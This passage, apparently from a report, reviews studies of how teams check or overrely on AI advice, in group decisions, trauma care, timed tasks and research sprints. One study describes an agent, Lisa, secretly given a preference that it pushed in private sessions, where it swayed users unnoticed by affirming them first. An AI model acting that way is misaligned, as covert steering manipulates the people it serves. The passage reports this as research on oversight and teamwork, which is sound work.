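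The experimenters deliberately gave RiskComp a blind spot by removing Black defendants with few earlier crimes from its training data. It was right for 66% of defendants overall, but for only 48% of that group.

Some groups had no devil's advocate, while others had one of four versions, all using the language model GPT-3.5. The devil's advocate argued against either RiskComp or the group's majority opinion. It either asked critical questions at the start or responded throughout to what people said.

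| | Questions at the start only | Takes part throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Argues against the AI | Slightly less underreliance, not clearly significant, mainly on unfamiliar cases | Significantly more appropriate reliance, mainly on familiar cases |
| Argues against the majority | No significant effect | No significant effect |

The version that argued with the group about RiskComp's recommendation worked best, but mainly for the kinds of defendants in RiskComp's training data. The benefit was much less clear for the category missing from that data, where the group most needed help because the recommendations were no better than chance. The questions-only version was meant to make groups doubt the AI, but if anything they rejected fewer of its correct recommendations. One possible explanation is that the questions led people to look for reasons behind a recommendation, and they sometimes found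 good ones.

Groups with the most effective version of the devil's advocate gave their own performance and teamwork the lowest ratings, so a team that judged the role by how the meeting felt would probably drop that version. Most measures of workload barely changed, so a devil's advocate need not be a heavy burden.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, used a similar tool to support a member with a minority view. They formed 12 groups of four, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The seniors believed they would decide whether the junior received a bonus, and the experimenters gave the seniors background information that favored a different choice from the junior's. Each group did two 20-minute business tasks, such as choosing whom to promote. In one task, an AI argued against the majority's view after roughly every eight messages.

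On a seven-point scale, average satisfaction with the process rose from 5.10 to 5.55 with the AI, and satisfaction with the decision rose from 5.31 to 5.89. Both seniors and juniors were more satisfied. Juniors' sense that they could safely speak up rose from 3.67 to 4.08, still far below the seniors' 6.17, but with only 12 juniors the rise could easily be due to chance. One junior was glad not to be alone in disagreeing. One senior found the counterarguments useful at first but later tended to ignore them.

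The tasks had no correct answers and the AI gave no recommendation of its own, so the study could not test whether support for a minority reduces overreliance. Its results suggest that an AI can support the junior in an argument without changing the junior's standing in the group, since the seniors still controlled the bonus.

### A second opinion, or several AI advisers

A colleague's second opinion is a more familiar source of dissent. A team can provide one with every AI recommendation or only on request. Always providing one takes the most labor and exposes people to bad objections as well as good ones. Providing one only on request saves time, but a person who is confidently wrong has little reason to ask. According to *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), research on second opinions has examined how they change people's reliance on an AI recommendation but has not directly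 addressed the pressure to conform.

Tsuchiya and Baba studied that pressure when one person has several AI advisers. In their main experiment, 260 people each made 50 predictions about strangers' incomes, reoffending or interest in a second date. They answered privately, saw advice from one, three or five AI models, and then gave a final answer. Every model was right 70% of the time.

With three advisers instead of one, average accuracy rose from 71% to 74% on incomes, and median accuracy rose from 64% to 68% on dating. Accuracy did not change significantly on the third task, reoffending, and five advisers brought no further benefit. People's reliance on a panel depended on whether its members agreed, and they generally did not rely more on a larger one.

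| Task | Kept a correct answer when most advisers were wrong: unanimous / split 2–1 | Switched to a correct answer when most advisers were right: unanimous / split 2–1 |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% / 60% | 90% / 46% |
| Reoffending | 42% / 75% | 54% / 31% |
| Dating | 32% / 65% | 59% / 37% |

With one dissenter among three advisers, people were much more likely to keep a correct answer against a wrong majority, but much less likely to adopt a correct answer from the majority. A single dissenter thus reduced overreliance but increased underreliance. The experimenters did not choose when the advisers would disagree, so the split cases may also have been harder. When five advisers split three to two, their advice no longer improved accuracy.

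Following a unanimous panel can be reasonable. Some participants said they treated the advisers' answers as votes, and when all five advisers agreed, they were usually right. Others said repeated similar opinions felt like pressure, although average ratings of pressure were low. In a further experiment with 88 people, more human-like advisers seemed more useful in some tasks but did not change average performance.

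The danger is treating agreement as independent confirmation. These advisers were decision trees, simple models that reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, all trained on the same 500 cases. Models with the same training data tend to share mistakes, like the programs in Eckhardt and Lee's proof. If a team asks three similar chatbots to check a figure, three matching answers may verify very little, and looking the figure up once in the annual report would be better evidence.

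### When each member knows something different

So far, everyone in a group has seen the same facts. In a hidden-profile task, each member shares some facts with the whole group and has others that no one else has. The shared facts favor the wrong option, or each member's facts favor a different option, so the group can find the best one only by combining what its members know. Groups often fail because they spend their time discussing facts everyone already has and comparing their initial preferences.

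Split checking puts a team in much the same position. If one analyst has checked revenue figures and another has checked names and dates, each knows about problems the other hasn't seen. The checking is of little use to the final decision unless they tell each other what they found.

Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025), in *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?*, gave 81 student teams a hidden profile task, to choose an airline pilot from four candidates. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, and the others each had four good and six bad. But each participant saw only six of the ten points about each candidate, and most of the shared points made the best candidate look worse than the rest. Participants memorized the points they saw and then talked face to face for up to 30 minutes.

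Some teams consisted of three people. Others had three people and a chatbot that had all three members' facts. In the remaining teams, two people worked with a chatbot that had the third member's facts. Participants knew the chatbot had relevant information, but not how much.

| Team | Chatbot's recommendation | Teams that accepted it | Teams that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people | None | – | 28% |
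| Three people, chatbot with all the facts | Right | 79% | 68% |
| Two people, chatbot with one member's facts | Wrong | 41% | 29% |

Teams were much better here than the COMPAS groups at telling good advice from bad. Their ability to check the chatbot's facts would explain this well. When the chatbot had all the facts, at least one person had memorized each of them, so the team could confirm them one by one. When it had only one member's facts, some were new to both people, and neither could confirm them. These teams discussed the chatbot's unique facts intensively but trusted the chatbot less, and Zercher and colleagues suggest this was because they couldn't confirm those facts.

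Rejecting bad advice was not enough to find the right answer. Of the 13 teams known to have rejected the partly informed chatbot's recommendation, at least five chose another wrong candidate. All eight successful teams in that condition had a member who preferred the best candidate before the discussion. The chatbot gave correct and necessary facts but drew the wrong conclusion, and most teams failed to separate the two. They might have done better if the chatbot had given only the facts.

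Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, tested an AI that had neither facts nor a recommendation. They asked 138 groups of three people to meet in an online chat and choose the best of three candidates for a faculty job. Each person knew four public facts and two private ones about each candidate, and each person's facts favored a different candidate. The language model GPT-5 followed the chat in two-thirds of the groups. When it judged that help was needed, it could summarize the discussion, argue for another option or encourage a quiet member to speak. In some groups it wrote to everyone, and in others it sent each member private messages.

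Without the AI, 15 of 46 groups (33%) unanimously chose the right candidate. With it, 26 of 46 (57%) did so under each arrangement. The AI produced this large improvement even though it could not determine the right candidate. It recommended nobody, so the groups had no recommendation to overrely on.

Some of the gain may reflect easier agreement rather than better judgment. A group counted as correct only if all three members chose the right candidate, so a group with two correct votes counted as a failure, although it would have made the right choice under majority rule. The odds of a unanimous vote for any candidate, right or wrong, were over four times as high in groups with the AI.

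The two arrangements seem to have helped in different ways. When the AI addressed the whole group, members revealed an average of 2.3 private facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 in groups without the AI. When it wrote to members privately, the average was 1.9, which was not a significant increase, but members repeated public facts about half as often as in groups without the AI. Córdova and colleagues suggest that private messages may have helped people accept information that contradicted their first choice.

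Participants preferred the shared facilitator on all eight questions about its usefulness, and the preference was significant on seven. Some who received private messages disliked that others saw different ones. Shared messages also help a team checking AI output because everyone can see what the facilitator has asked and who has answered.

### How much time the groups had

Only some of these experiments had a time limit. The puzzle teams had three minutes per puzzle, the pilot-selection teams had up to 30 minutes, and the groups of seniors and juniors had 20 minutes per task. The COMPAS experiment had no limit per case, but participants who did nothing for two minutes lost their place in the group. RiskComp groups talked until nobody had more to add. The faculty-hiring groups had to talk for at least five minutes.

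None of the experiments varied how much time groups had, so the effect of a deadline on group reliance is still unknown. Experiments that do vary the time available have mostly tested people deciding alone. The tie-breaking calculation suggests that a group that settles unresolved disagreements by following the AI might rely on it more as a deadline approached, because less time to talk would leave more disagreements unresolved. A group could avoid this effect by choosing another default beforehand, such as referring disputed cases to a named person.

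## Trauma care: when the advice arrives after the decision

When an ambulance brings in a badly injured patient, the hospital's trauma team has minutes to find the most dangerous injuries and decide how to treat them. Clinicians call this stage resuscitation. *Addressing Teamwork Delays during Life-Saving Interventions through an Activity Theory-Informed Analysis* cites research in which each minute of delay raised mortality by 5% among patients who needed massive blood transfusions. But unnecessary transfusions and operations also carry risks, so the team still has to check before treating.

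AI still plays a small part in emergency care. Kun, Mokryn and Shaer (2026) interviewed 25 emergency medical services clinicians in the United States and describe the use of AI in that field as limited. Most of what we know about how trauma teams might check AI advice comes from simulations and from studies of teams working without AI.

### Who does what in the room

*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes how trauma teams at Children's National Hospital in Washington, D.C., divide the work. A senior surgical trainee and an emergency physician lead the team together. Trauma leaders typically stand at the foot of the bed and listen. The ambulance crew reports how the injury happened and what treatment the patient has had. A junior surgical resident checks the patient's airway, breathing, circulation and mental status, then examines the patient from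 head to toe, calling out the findings. Nurses at the bedside measure vital signs and place intravenous lines.

The team is thus doing a form of split checking, in which the leaders depend on facts others have gathered. It helps if everyone knows who has which facts. Carnegie Mellon University reports that patients whose trauma teams were good at knowing this spent an average of 1.9 fewer days in intensive care and 3.3 fewer days in the hospital. The researchers adjusted for injury severity and team members' experience, but the finding is still a correlation.

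Relying on spoken reports also makes it harder for leaders to check an AI recommendation. If the software uses the same findings as the leaders, an injury that the examiner misses will be left out of both the recommendation and the leaders' own judgment. Leaders can catch bad reasoning by comparing the recommendation with the reports, but they need a scan or another look at the patient to find errors in the reports themselves.

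### Thirty-five providers and a simulated AI

Mastrianni and colleagues tested two versions of a decision-support screen with 35 medical providers from six health systems, nearly all of them physicians or surgeons. Each participant worked online through 12 simulated cases based on real children the hospital had treated. In each case, a recorded voice gave the ambulance report and examination findings in about 90 seconds. Participants could answer during the recording or in the 30 seconds after it. The researchers analyzed two decisions per case: whether the child needed a blood transfusion and whether they needed brain surgery.

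For three cases, participants had no AI support. For another three, the screen collected the findings as the voice reported them and highlighted abnormal ones. For the other six, the screen also displayed a recommendation about each treatment after the report ended. Each participant saw 12 recommendations, which the researchers had scripted so that nine were right and three were wrong. They told participants that the system could make mistakes, but not how often.

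The researchers deliberately chose borderline cases, where the right answer is hard to establish. For transfusions, two physicians independently reviewed each patient's chart, and the researchers dropped four cases on which the physicians disagreed. For brain surgery, the "right" answer was whatever had happened to the child, so a participant who disagreed with the original surgeons counted as wrong.

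The percentages below come from Drexel University's *How and When Could AI Be Used in Emergency Medicine?*, and the odds ratios come from the paper. The odds are the chance of a correct decision divided by the chance of an incorrect one. The ratios adjust for factors such as the provider's specialty and whether the decision was borderline.

| Support | Correct decisions | Odds ratio, compared with no support | Significant? |
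|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.8% | – | – |
| Information only | 56.3% | 1.26 | No |
| Information and recommendations | 64.4% | 1.80 | Yes |

Providers did better with information and recommendations than with no support, and they took no longer to decide. It is less clear whether the recommendations themselves helped, because the direct comparison between the screens with and without them was not significant, and accuracy did not detectably depend on whether a recommendation was right or wrong.

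The timing of the answers gives another reason for doubt. The two screens worked the same way until the report ended, but the final answers that participants chose during the report were right 64% of the time when a recommendation was due and 55% of the time with information only. The 64% excludes people who corrected an early mistake after seeing the recommendation, but they were too few to explain the gap. Expecting a recommendation may have made participants more careful. The cases may also have differed in ways the analysis missed, or the gap may be partly chance.

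### What happened to 408 recommendations

The researchers excluded one participant's decisions because of technical problems. That left 34 people with 12 recommendations each, or 408 in total.

| What the provider did | Right recommendations | Wrong recommendations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved to the next case before the recommendation appeared | 103 | 31 | 134 |
| Kept an answer chosen before it appeared | 139 | 55 | 194 |
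| Gave a first answer or changed an answer after it appeared | 62 | 15 | 77 |
| Ran out of time without answering | 2 | 1 | 3 |

A third of the recommendations came too late for anyone to see them. Nearly half appeared after the provider had chosen an answer, and the answer did not change. Fewer than one in five came before the provider gave a first answer or changed an earlier one.

The time limit does not explain this, since participants ran out of time in only eight of the experiment's 816 decisions. They made up their minds early. In about half of all decisions, they chose a first answer after hearing the ambulance report and the first vital signs taken in the hospital, but before the examination findings. They changed their answers in only 11% of decisions. Another 30 seconds at the end would probably have made little difference.

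In effect, the AI was a weak second check on the provider's decision. When a right recommendation contradicted an early wrong answer, providers corrected the answer 15 times and kept it 51 times. When a wrong recommendation contradicted an early right answer, they gave up the answer twice and kept it 29 times. Late advice therefore caused little overreliance, but providers corrected fewer than a quarter of the mistakes it contradicted. The data do not show whether providers who kept a wrong answer had considered the recommendation or never looked at it.

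Both probably happened. Eighteen participants said they had considered the recommendations, and some said that a conflicting one made them stop and think. Twelve said they had ignored them. Some of these twelve thought the recommendations lacked nuance, and others distrusted systems when they didn't know how the developers had trained them. Yet when Mastrianni and colleagues had earlier asked 19 physicians what such a screen should show, 17 wanted recommended treatments and only three wanted details of how well the system performed. A busy team's screen may not have room for that information, so hospitals would have to teach it beforehand.

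### Overruling the AI in front of colleagues

The providers in this experiment had no colleagues to consult and nobody who would see them reject a recommendation, so the results do not show how a team would treat the same advice.

Participants expected the presence of a team to matter. Some worried that if they went against the AI, their colleagues might trust them less or they might face legal trouble. One surgical resident, who assumed the AI's training reflected the best standards, expected to be more afraid of contradicting it in a real emergency. Another thought that overruling it would be hard but possible, because physicians already learn to disagree with test results.

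Physicians whom the researchers interviewed while designing the screen worried that if the hospital stores the AI's recommendations in patients' records, a lawyer could later ask why a provider ignored one. That would give an unsure provider a reason to follow the AI unrelated to whether it is right. The groups that settled disagreements by going with COMPAS had no such legal worries, so a trauma team might be even more inclined to follow the AI.

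It may also be unclear who has the authority to overrule the AI. For *Beyond Decision Making*, Mastrianni, Kmetz-Cutrone and colleagues (2025) reviewed videos of 12 pediatric resuscitations and reanalyzed 27 interviews with trauma team members. They found that agency, roughly the power to decide and act, can shift within a team during an emergency. They argue that designers should consider how a system affects agency and collaboration as well as the quality of decisions. They also suggest that AI, like clinical practice guidelines, may influence how providers train and how they look at patients.

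*Dynamic Delegation*, an earlier study by Klein, Ziegert and colleagues, found that senior leaders in a trauma center rapidly and repeatedly handed the lead to junior colleagues and took it back. Klein spent ten months studying trauma teams at the Shock Trauma Center in Baltimore, according to Knowledge at Wharton. If the lead changes within minutes, advice meant for the leader can reach someone who is no longer in charge, or a junior physician who has just taken over and feels least able to reject it.

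Yun, Faraj and colleagues (2003) observed trauma teams for six months for *Team leadership and coordination in trauma resuscitation*. They concluded that directive leadership works better when the patient is severely injured or the team is inexperienced, and that leaders do better to share control when the team is experienced or the patient is less severely injured. This complicates checking, because the team has most reason to follow one person's orders when a mistake would do the most harm, and a member who thinks the AI has detected something may then find it hardest to interrupt.

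### Less time favors the answer that came first

Other researchers have varied how much time people have and when they see AI advice. Their participants were online workers or other non-experts who decided alone, on tasks with much lower stakes. The results at first seem to conflict.

In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) asked 47 people to predict whether students would pass a course. Participants practiced on 15 cases and learned that the AI was 85% accurate. In the test, they saw the AI's prediction from the start and had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each student. In eight of the 36 test cases, the researchers replaced a correct prediction with the opposite one, so participants had reason to doubt it.

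People disagreed with these wrong predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% of the time when they had 25. In the other cases, they disagreed only about 10% of the time, however long they had. Extra time thus helped people reject the AI when they had grounds to, without making them more skeptical of it in general. Because each person saw only two of the altered predictions at each time limit, the true increase could be from about 2 to 27 percentage points.

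In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) had people answer before they saw the AI's suggestion. The tasks involved spatial reasoning and estimating how many objects there were. People generally stuck to their first answers, but they followed the AI more often when they had longer to reconsider. More time therefore made people agree with the AI less in one experiment and more in the other.

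Anchoring can explain both results. Moving away from a first answer takes effort, and people stop sooner when they have little time. A shorter time limit favored the first answer in both studies, whether it came from the AI, as in Rastogi's experiment, or from the participants themselves, as in Cao's. Mastrianni and colleagues interpret the two studies this way, and anchoring would also explain why the providers in their own study kept so many early answers.

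In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2024) tested both orders with the same task. Their main experiment had 316 participants, who spent 20 minutes choosing medicines for imaginary aliens by applying a set of rules to each alien's symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Some participants saw two timers, one for the whole session and one suggesting a limit of a minute per alien.

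| | Accuracy: no timers / timers | Seconds per patient: no timers / timers | Followed a wrong or inferior recommendation: no timers / timers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66% / 51% | 86 / 44 | – |
| AI's answer first | 77% / 74% | 76 / 41 | 41% / 59% |
| Own answer first | 79% / 76% | 79 / 55 | 36% / 44% |

*Accuracy gives half credit for an inferior medicine.*

Time pressure clearly increased overreliance when people saw the AI's answer first. When they gave their own answer first, the increase was smaller and uncertain. Accuracy was similar for both orders because the AI was usually right. Seeing the AI's answer first was faster, and at these speeds a person would treat about 29 patients in 20 minutes, compared with about 22 when answering first. The extra speed is useful for someone with many routine items to check, where an occasional error does little harm, but less so for a trauma team,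 which cannot make up for a mistake with one patient by treating others faster.

In an earlier experiment with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues switched the timers on and off every five minutes. Once participants had worked with the timers, they kept much the same pace without them. A team used to hurrying may also keep hurrying when it has more time, which fits the trauma providers' habit of moving on before they had to.

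Some people also overrelied on the AI more than others, and these differences were fairly stable throughout a session. With timers running, those who overrelied more scored 70% on hard puzzles when they answered first and 55% when they saw the AI's answer first. The others did about as well either way and were faster with the AI's answer first. This exploratory analysis suggests that the best order depends on the person as well as the task.

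### When the first answer is only a guess

An experiment on judging hotel reviews fits this explanation less well. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, asked 302 people to decide whether reviews were genuine or fake. Participants answered, saw the AI's verdict and then gave a final answer. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was wrong half the time. Some participants saw only the verdict, some also saw highlighted words that had influenced it, and others saw a written explanation from ChatGPT.

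For a third of the reviews, participants earned a bonus only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds. They hurried more than they needed to, taking about 20 seconds instead of the 30 they took without a limit. Under the time limit, those who saw ChatGPT's explanations became significantly less likely to switch from a wrong answer to the AI's right one, as anchoring to their own answers would predict. But they also became significantly less likely to keep a right answer when the AI was wrong, which is the opposite of what anchoring would predict.

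The difficulty of the task may explain this. People can tell fake reviews from genuine ones only about 55% of the time, so a hurried first answer was little more than a guess. ChatGPT could also write a plausible explanation for either verdict. Participants had little reason to keep their own answers and little time to find the flaws in the explanation. A trauma physician usually has much better grounds for deciding that a child needs blood.

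The effect of a deadline therefore depends on which part of the process it shortens. People tend to keep their first answer when they have less time after the advice arrives, and that answer may be weaker if they had less time to form it. Cao and colleagues varied the two periods separately and found a fairly consistent effect only for the time after the advice. The effect of shortening the time before it depended on the task.

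Haduong and Smith also raised the stakes by charging participants 80 cents for each wrong answer. They expected this to make people use advice more appropriately, but people who saw ChatGPT's explanations, or no explanation, became somewhat less likely to keep a right answer when the AI was wrong. Telling people how much depends on their decision may be a poor substitute for giving them time to check it.

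### Who should see the advice, and when

No single time for giving the AI's recommendation keeps a trauma team from anchoring. An early recommendation can influence the decision, but it is based on fewer findings, and the team may anchor on it. A later one can be more accurate, but the leaders may already have decided. Mastrianni and colleagues point out that software for reading medical images avoids this problem because it can prepare its advice before the physician opens the image. In a resuscitation, the AI gets the information at the same time as the team or later.

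A system could avoid this problem by offering something other than a recommendation while the leaders are still forming a view. Mastrianni and colleagues suggest that the screen could list what nobody has examined yet. It could also estimate how likely a missing result is to change the recommendation and how long the result will take. A leader about to order blood based on the first vital signs would then see that the examination was incomplete. The team can check a list of missing findings at a glance, without reasoning through the whole case as they would to check a recommendation.

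The AI could then give its recommendation when a leader is about to order a treatment, rather than at the end of the report. In the experiment, a provider who had moved on never saw the advice. In a real trauma room, staff still have to fetch the blood or prepare the operating room after a leader decides, so the leader may have time to reconsider. If mortality rises evenly by 5% a minute, a ten-second pause would raise it by less than 1%, although a long discussion could do serious harm.

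If a team has two leaders, another option is for one to see the AI's recommendation early and compare it with the findings while the other listens to the reports and forms an independent view. They would compare conclusions before ordering a major treatment. One leader would have had time to check the AI's advice, and the other's view would not be anchored on it. The advice would also be less public, so rejecting it might be less awkward.

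None of these studies tested that arrangement, and it has drawbacks. The leader who sees the advice has to keep quiet about it at first, and other members can't catch errors in it. Physicians who helped design the screen wanted the whole team to see it so that everyone had the same picture of the patient. A compromise would be to show everyone the findings but show only one leader the recommendation. When someone else takes over as leader, the team would also need to say who is now responsible for checking the AI.

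A team could also reserve pauses for the recommendations most likely to be wrong. Rastogi and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, a person with a fixed amount of time should spend as little as possible on cases where the AI is confident and the rest on cases where it is not. For example, if a third of the predictions were uncertain, someone with an average of 15 seconds per case could spend 10 seconds on each confident prediction and 25 on each uncertain one. The proof assumes that extra time improves decisions when the AI is uncertain but never when it is confident, and the second assumption fails if the AI is often confidently wrong.

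In a second experiment, this policy produced about the same overall accuracy as giving every case equal time. But when people also saw how confident the AI was, the policy helped them reject wrong predictions that the AI was unsure of. A trauma team cannot divide its minutes so precisely, but it could agree beforehand to pause when the AI is unsure or contradicts the leader's plan.

Finally, a hospital needs to decide who may overrule the AI and what legal protection they will have. Mastrianni and colleagues recommend clear policies on this, which may need to differ by team role. Without them, providers can lose some authority to the AI while keeping all the responsibility. A hospital could let the current leader overrule the AI by stating one finding that counts against its recommendation. This would take a few seconds, and a colleague who knew the finding was wrong could say so before treatment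 began.

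## Research sprints, hackathons and student projects: when checking is skipped

Members of a research or software team often sit at separate computers, each with an AI tool whose answers nobody else sees, whereas everyone in a trauma room hears the same findings. Several small studies suggest how checking suffers when people work separately like this, although their most striking numbers are easy to misread.

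### A paper in 100 minutes

Sankaran and Banerjee (2026), in *We Ran a Research Sprint with AI*, describe a session in which twelve applied AI researchers from one organization, working in three teams of four, tried to produce an empirical paper in 100 minutes. The topic was recording how a research idea develops, and finding the gaps in it, when people work with AI agents. Each stage, from choosing an idea to writing up, had a fixed cutoff. The researchers already knew the AI tools, which included Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot, and could use them however they liked. Nobody told them how to divide the work.

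A silent observer sat with each team and logged the team's interactions with AI, noting whether it accepted, modified or rejected the output, or left the matter unresolved. Participants also filled in short surveys between stages and answered critical questions at the end.

The observers logged 33 interactions. The teams accepted one output as it was, modified five and rejected none. The other 27 entries have no recorded outcome.

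Sankaran and Banerjee warn against concluding that the teams left 27 outputs unchecked. An observer could record an outcome only when the team visibly made a decision. The outcome would be left blank if a researcher found a mistake in an answer and silently dropped it, or if the observer was too busy to keep up. The log probably also missed many interactions, since it contains only 33, fewer than three per researcher. It is better evidence that the teams did little evaluation openly than that they did little at all.

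### Output that outpaces the team

Participants' own statements are stronger evidence that they skipped checks. One team said during the session that it had no time to take in the AI's results and make informed decisions about them. Two teams said they had "plowed ahead" instead of vetting. Copying material between the shared workspace and Claude Code, an AI coding agent, took up some of the time teams could have spent checking.

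Sankaran and Banerjee call this a consumption bottleneck, meaning that AI produces output faster than the team can read it closely enough to catch claims that are wrong in substance.

Keeping up with AI output is harder for a team than for one person when each page needs a second reader. Suppose each of four researchers gets a page from an AI every five minutes and needs three minutes to read a page closely. Each can keep up with their own pages. But if a teammate also has to read each page, everyone has six minutes of reading to do every five minutes. The team then has to drop the second reading, slow the AI down or let pages through unread.

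Two of the teams changed how they worked. About half an hour in, one decided to design its experiment without AI. Sankaran and Banerjee point out that the team could not have recovered from a wrong output at this stage. The decision meant there was no AI output to check there, and the team kept the tools for other work. The other team gave up an "adversarial" style of prompting, which it said did not work well in the time available, and switched to direct requests. That simplified the work, but it may also have removed a source of criticism.

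Once the teams had settled their problem statements, the organizers gave the same problem to a system that writes papers without human help. It finished a complete draft within the session, but nobody there evaluated it, which left the checking to whoever read it later.

The claim in the paper's full title, that the AI worked and the research didn't, goes further than the evidence. Nobody independently scored the quality of the teams' papers or the automated draft. No comparison group worked without AI or with more time, and people writing a paper in 100 minutes would probably skip checks whatever tools they had. Unclear roles or lack of practice could also explain some of the trouble. All three teams reported similar problems, but they came from the same organization and worked under the same conditions. Sankaran and Banerjee present the bottleneck as a hypothesis for controlled studies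 to test.

### Wanting to check at a hackathon

At a hackathon, teams have a few hours or days to build something, usually software. For *Quick Build, Careful Check?*, Zhou, Serebrenik and Nolte (2026) interviewed four people from different teams at a 28-hour event in September 2025. All four said their teams had no rules about AI and everyone used their own tools, but they expected to check or edit AI output before using it. One person, whose team also compared answers from different models, described going through code line by line.

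A computer science student said in an interview that they normally gave the AI small tasks so they could understand each piece of code before adding it to the project. Because of the hackathon deadline, they had to let the AI write bigger pieces, and afterwards they worried about being unable to explain every detail. Small pieces are easier to review because the reviewer has less to work out at once and can catch a mistake before more code depends on it. Only this participant described giving up small tasks, so the interview is just one example of what a deadline can do and can't establish how often this happens.

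Another participant, a software engineer, lacked knowledge more than time. The engineer could usually tell when an AI was making things up in a familiar field, but this was a data science problem, and the engineer often could not judge whether the output was right. More time might not have helped much, but a teammate who knew the mathematics could have helped, though only if they saw the output.

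*Can you feel the vibes?* (Gama, Calegario and colleagues, 2025) combined interviews with a survey at a nine-hour hackathon in Brazil, where 31 students practiced "vibe coding", or building software by describing it to an AI. One student recalled that when time was tight, her team "threw things at the AI and problems started". Of the 27 students who answered the survey, 22 thought their finished application had a small or moderate number of bugs, two thought it had severe bugs and three thought it had none. The students' accounts of their habits describe what they meant to do, and the judges rewarded skillful use of AI, which may have encouraged students to describe those habits favorably.

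Accepting those bugs may have been reasonable. Most of the students said their application mostly worked, and a fault in a one-day prototype does little harm. Skipping the same checks would be much harder to justify in software that people will keep using.

The Brazilian event also shows how limiting AI use can backfire. Some tools allowed only a few requests, so students planned their prompts more carefully, but one team also waited until it could put as much as possible into a single request. That tends to produce large pieces of code, which are harder to review. Sankaran and Banerjee suggest that the tool instead hold back new output until the team has acknowledged what it already has, which would leave people free to work in small pieces.

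### Work that teammates cannot see

The second mechanism that Sankaran and Banerjee propose is the AI-induced research silo. Each researcher works in a private session with an AI, and these sessions replace decisions the team would otherwise make together.

One of the sprint's three teams received a summary of a hypothesis that Claude had drafted, full of acronyms that other members could not understand. In another, one member used their own judgment to combine everyone's results. A participant in the third wrote that AI multiplies personal work but not teamwork. Sankaran and Banerjee also note that within the first ten minutes, someone had left the research question to Claude without saying so.

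A second check takes more work when the AI was used in a private session. A teammate who receives only the result does not know what the AI was asked, which assumptions it was given, which alternatives its user rejected or what the user has already verified. The teammate must either reconstruct all this or trust the user, and is more likely to trust the user when a deadline is close.

In student projects, the work of checking AI-written code can fall to a teammate. For *LLMs Integration in Software Engineering Team Projects* (2024), Kharrufa, Alghamdi and colleagues surveyed 39 students at a British university after a seven-week project and interviewed eight of them. Some said AI helped less experienced programmers contribute. But one student spent hours fixing code without having been told that AI wrote it, and was baffled because the mistakes did not match the teammate's abilities. A student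 who managed a team's code had to debug contributions that the teammates who submitted them may not have understood.

The AI tools in that study are now old, and current ones make fewer mistakes. But a student can still hand over code without understanding it. In *LLM Use, Cheating, and Academic Integrity in Software Engineering Education* (2026), a student describes classmates who use AI for assignments and then ask for help debugging code they plainly don't understand. In each of these cases, the person who generated the code saved time, while a more capable or conscientious colleague did the checking.

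*I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* compares private and shared sessions more directly. Eighteen pairs met by video to discuss decisions at an imaginary school, such as how to divide the space in a school on Mars. An AI agent called Lisa could speak to them, and the researchers had secretly given it a preference to promote. In one arrangement, Lisa sat at the virtual table throughout. In another, it waited at the edge until someone invited it in. In the third, each person could talk to it only in a private room.

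People who used the private rooms always told their partner something about what Lisa had said, but they often reported only the parts that supported their own view. Some suggested that Lisa agreed with them when it might not have. People rarely challenged Lisa in private, and they mostly didn't notice its influence because it affirmed their ideas before adding its own. One pair had agreed to plan a course around cultural experiences, but both came back from their separate rooms talking about trade.

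When Lisa was in the shared space, partners questioned it together, and one person's objection encouraged the other to object. Some held back because they did not want to seem rude in front of their partner. Participants with strong assigned preferences reported looking out for errors more when Lisa waited to be invited than when they used it in private, but those with flexible preferences reported no significant difference. The evidence that shared sessions improve checking is therefore limited, and the tasks had no correct answers that could be used to measure any improvement.

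### Making the sessions visible

The teams in the research sprint asked for ways to share sessions and to work through the stages one after another instead of in parallel, and none asked for a stronger model. Sharing sessions is becoming easier. Córdova and colleagues note that organizations are starting to put shared assistants into team workspaces.

Sankaran and Banerjee propose that AI connect the researchers' separate work, point out conflicts and bring important claims to everyone before the team acts on them. They would first test a shared record of everyone's context together with checkpoints at which the team has to evaluate AI output. They have not yet built or tested this system.

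*Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at the clothing retailer Gap that suggests working together has its own drawbacks. Each of 194 pairs of employees had half an hour to write a one-page plan for adopting AI in their part of the company. Half the pairs could use Copilot however they liked. The others had to meet by video, talk through the plan and then have Copilot draft it from the transcript.

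Each group had 97 pairs. Among those free to work as they liked, 93 produced a document, compared with 71 of those told to follow the procedure. The documents averaged 15.6 and 10.7 on a 22-point scale. The groups also differed in when they worked, the first in the morning and the second in the afternoon. An AI model graded the documents and favored longer ones, which accounts for about a third of the gap. Among the 62 pairs assigned the procedure whose experience the researchers could classify, 23 never managed to meet, and another 17 met but did not use Copilot together. Even the 22 that followed the instructions scored well below the pairs in the other group.

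The poor results of this procedure show that a joint meeting can use up much of a short deadline. They don't show that checkpoints would fail, because the procedure made people draft together and had no separate step for checking. A team may do better to draft separately and share only what a checker needs. At the Brazilian hackathon, Gama and colleagues found one team that wrote its prompts in a shared document. If such a document also had columns for who checked each result and how, a team could see which results nobody had checked.

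### Do students check less in teams?

If private sessions and shared responsibility weaken checking, people are likely to check AI output less in teams than alone. *Less Deliberate in Teams* (Nizamani, Nizamani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 96 students on a university data analytics course after three individual assignments and three milestones of a team project. The two kinds of work alternated through the semester, so the study compares the same students working alone and in teams at roughly the same time.

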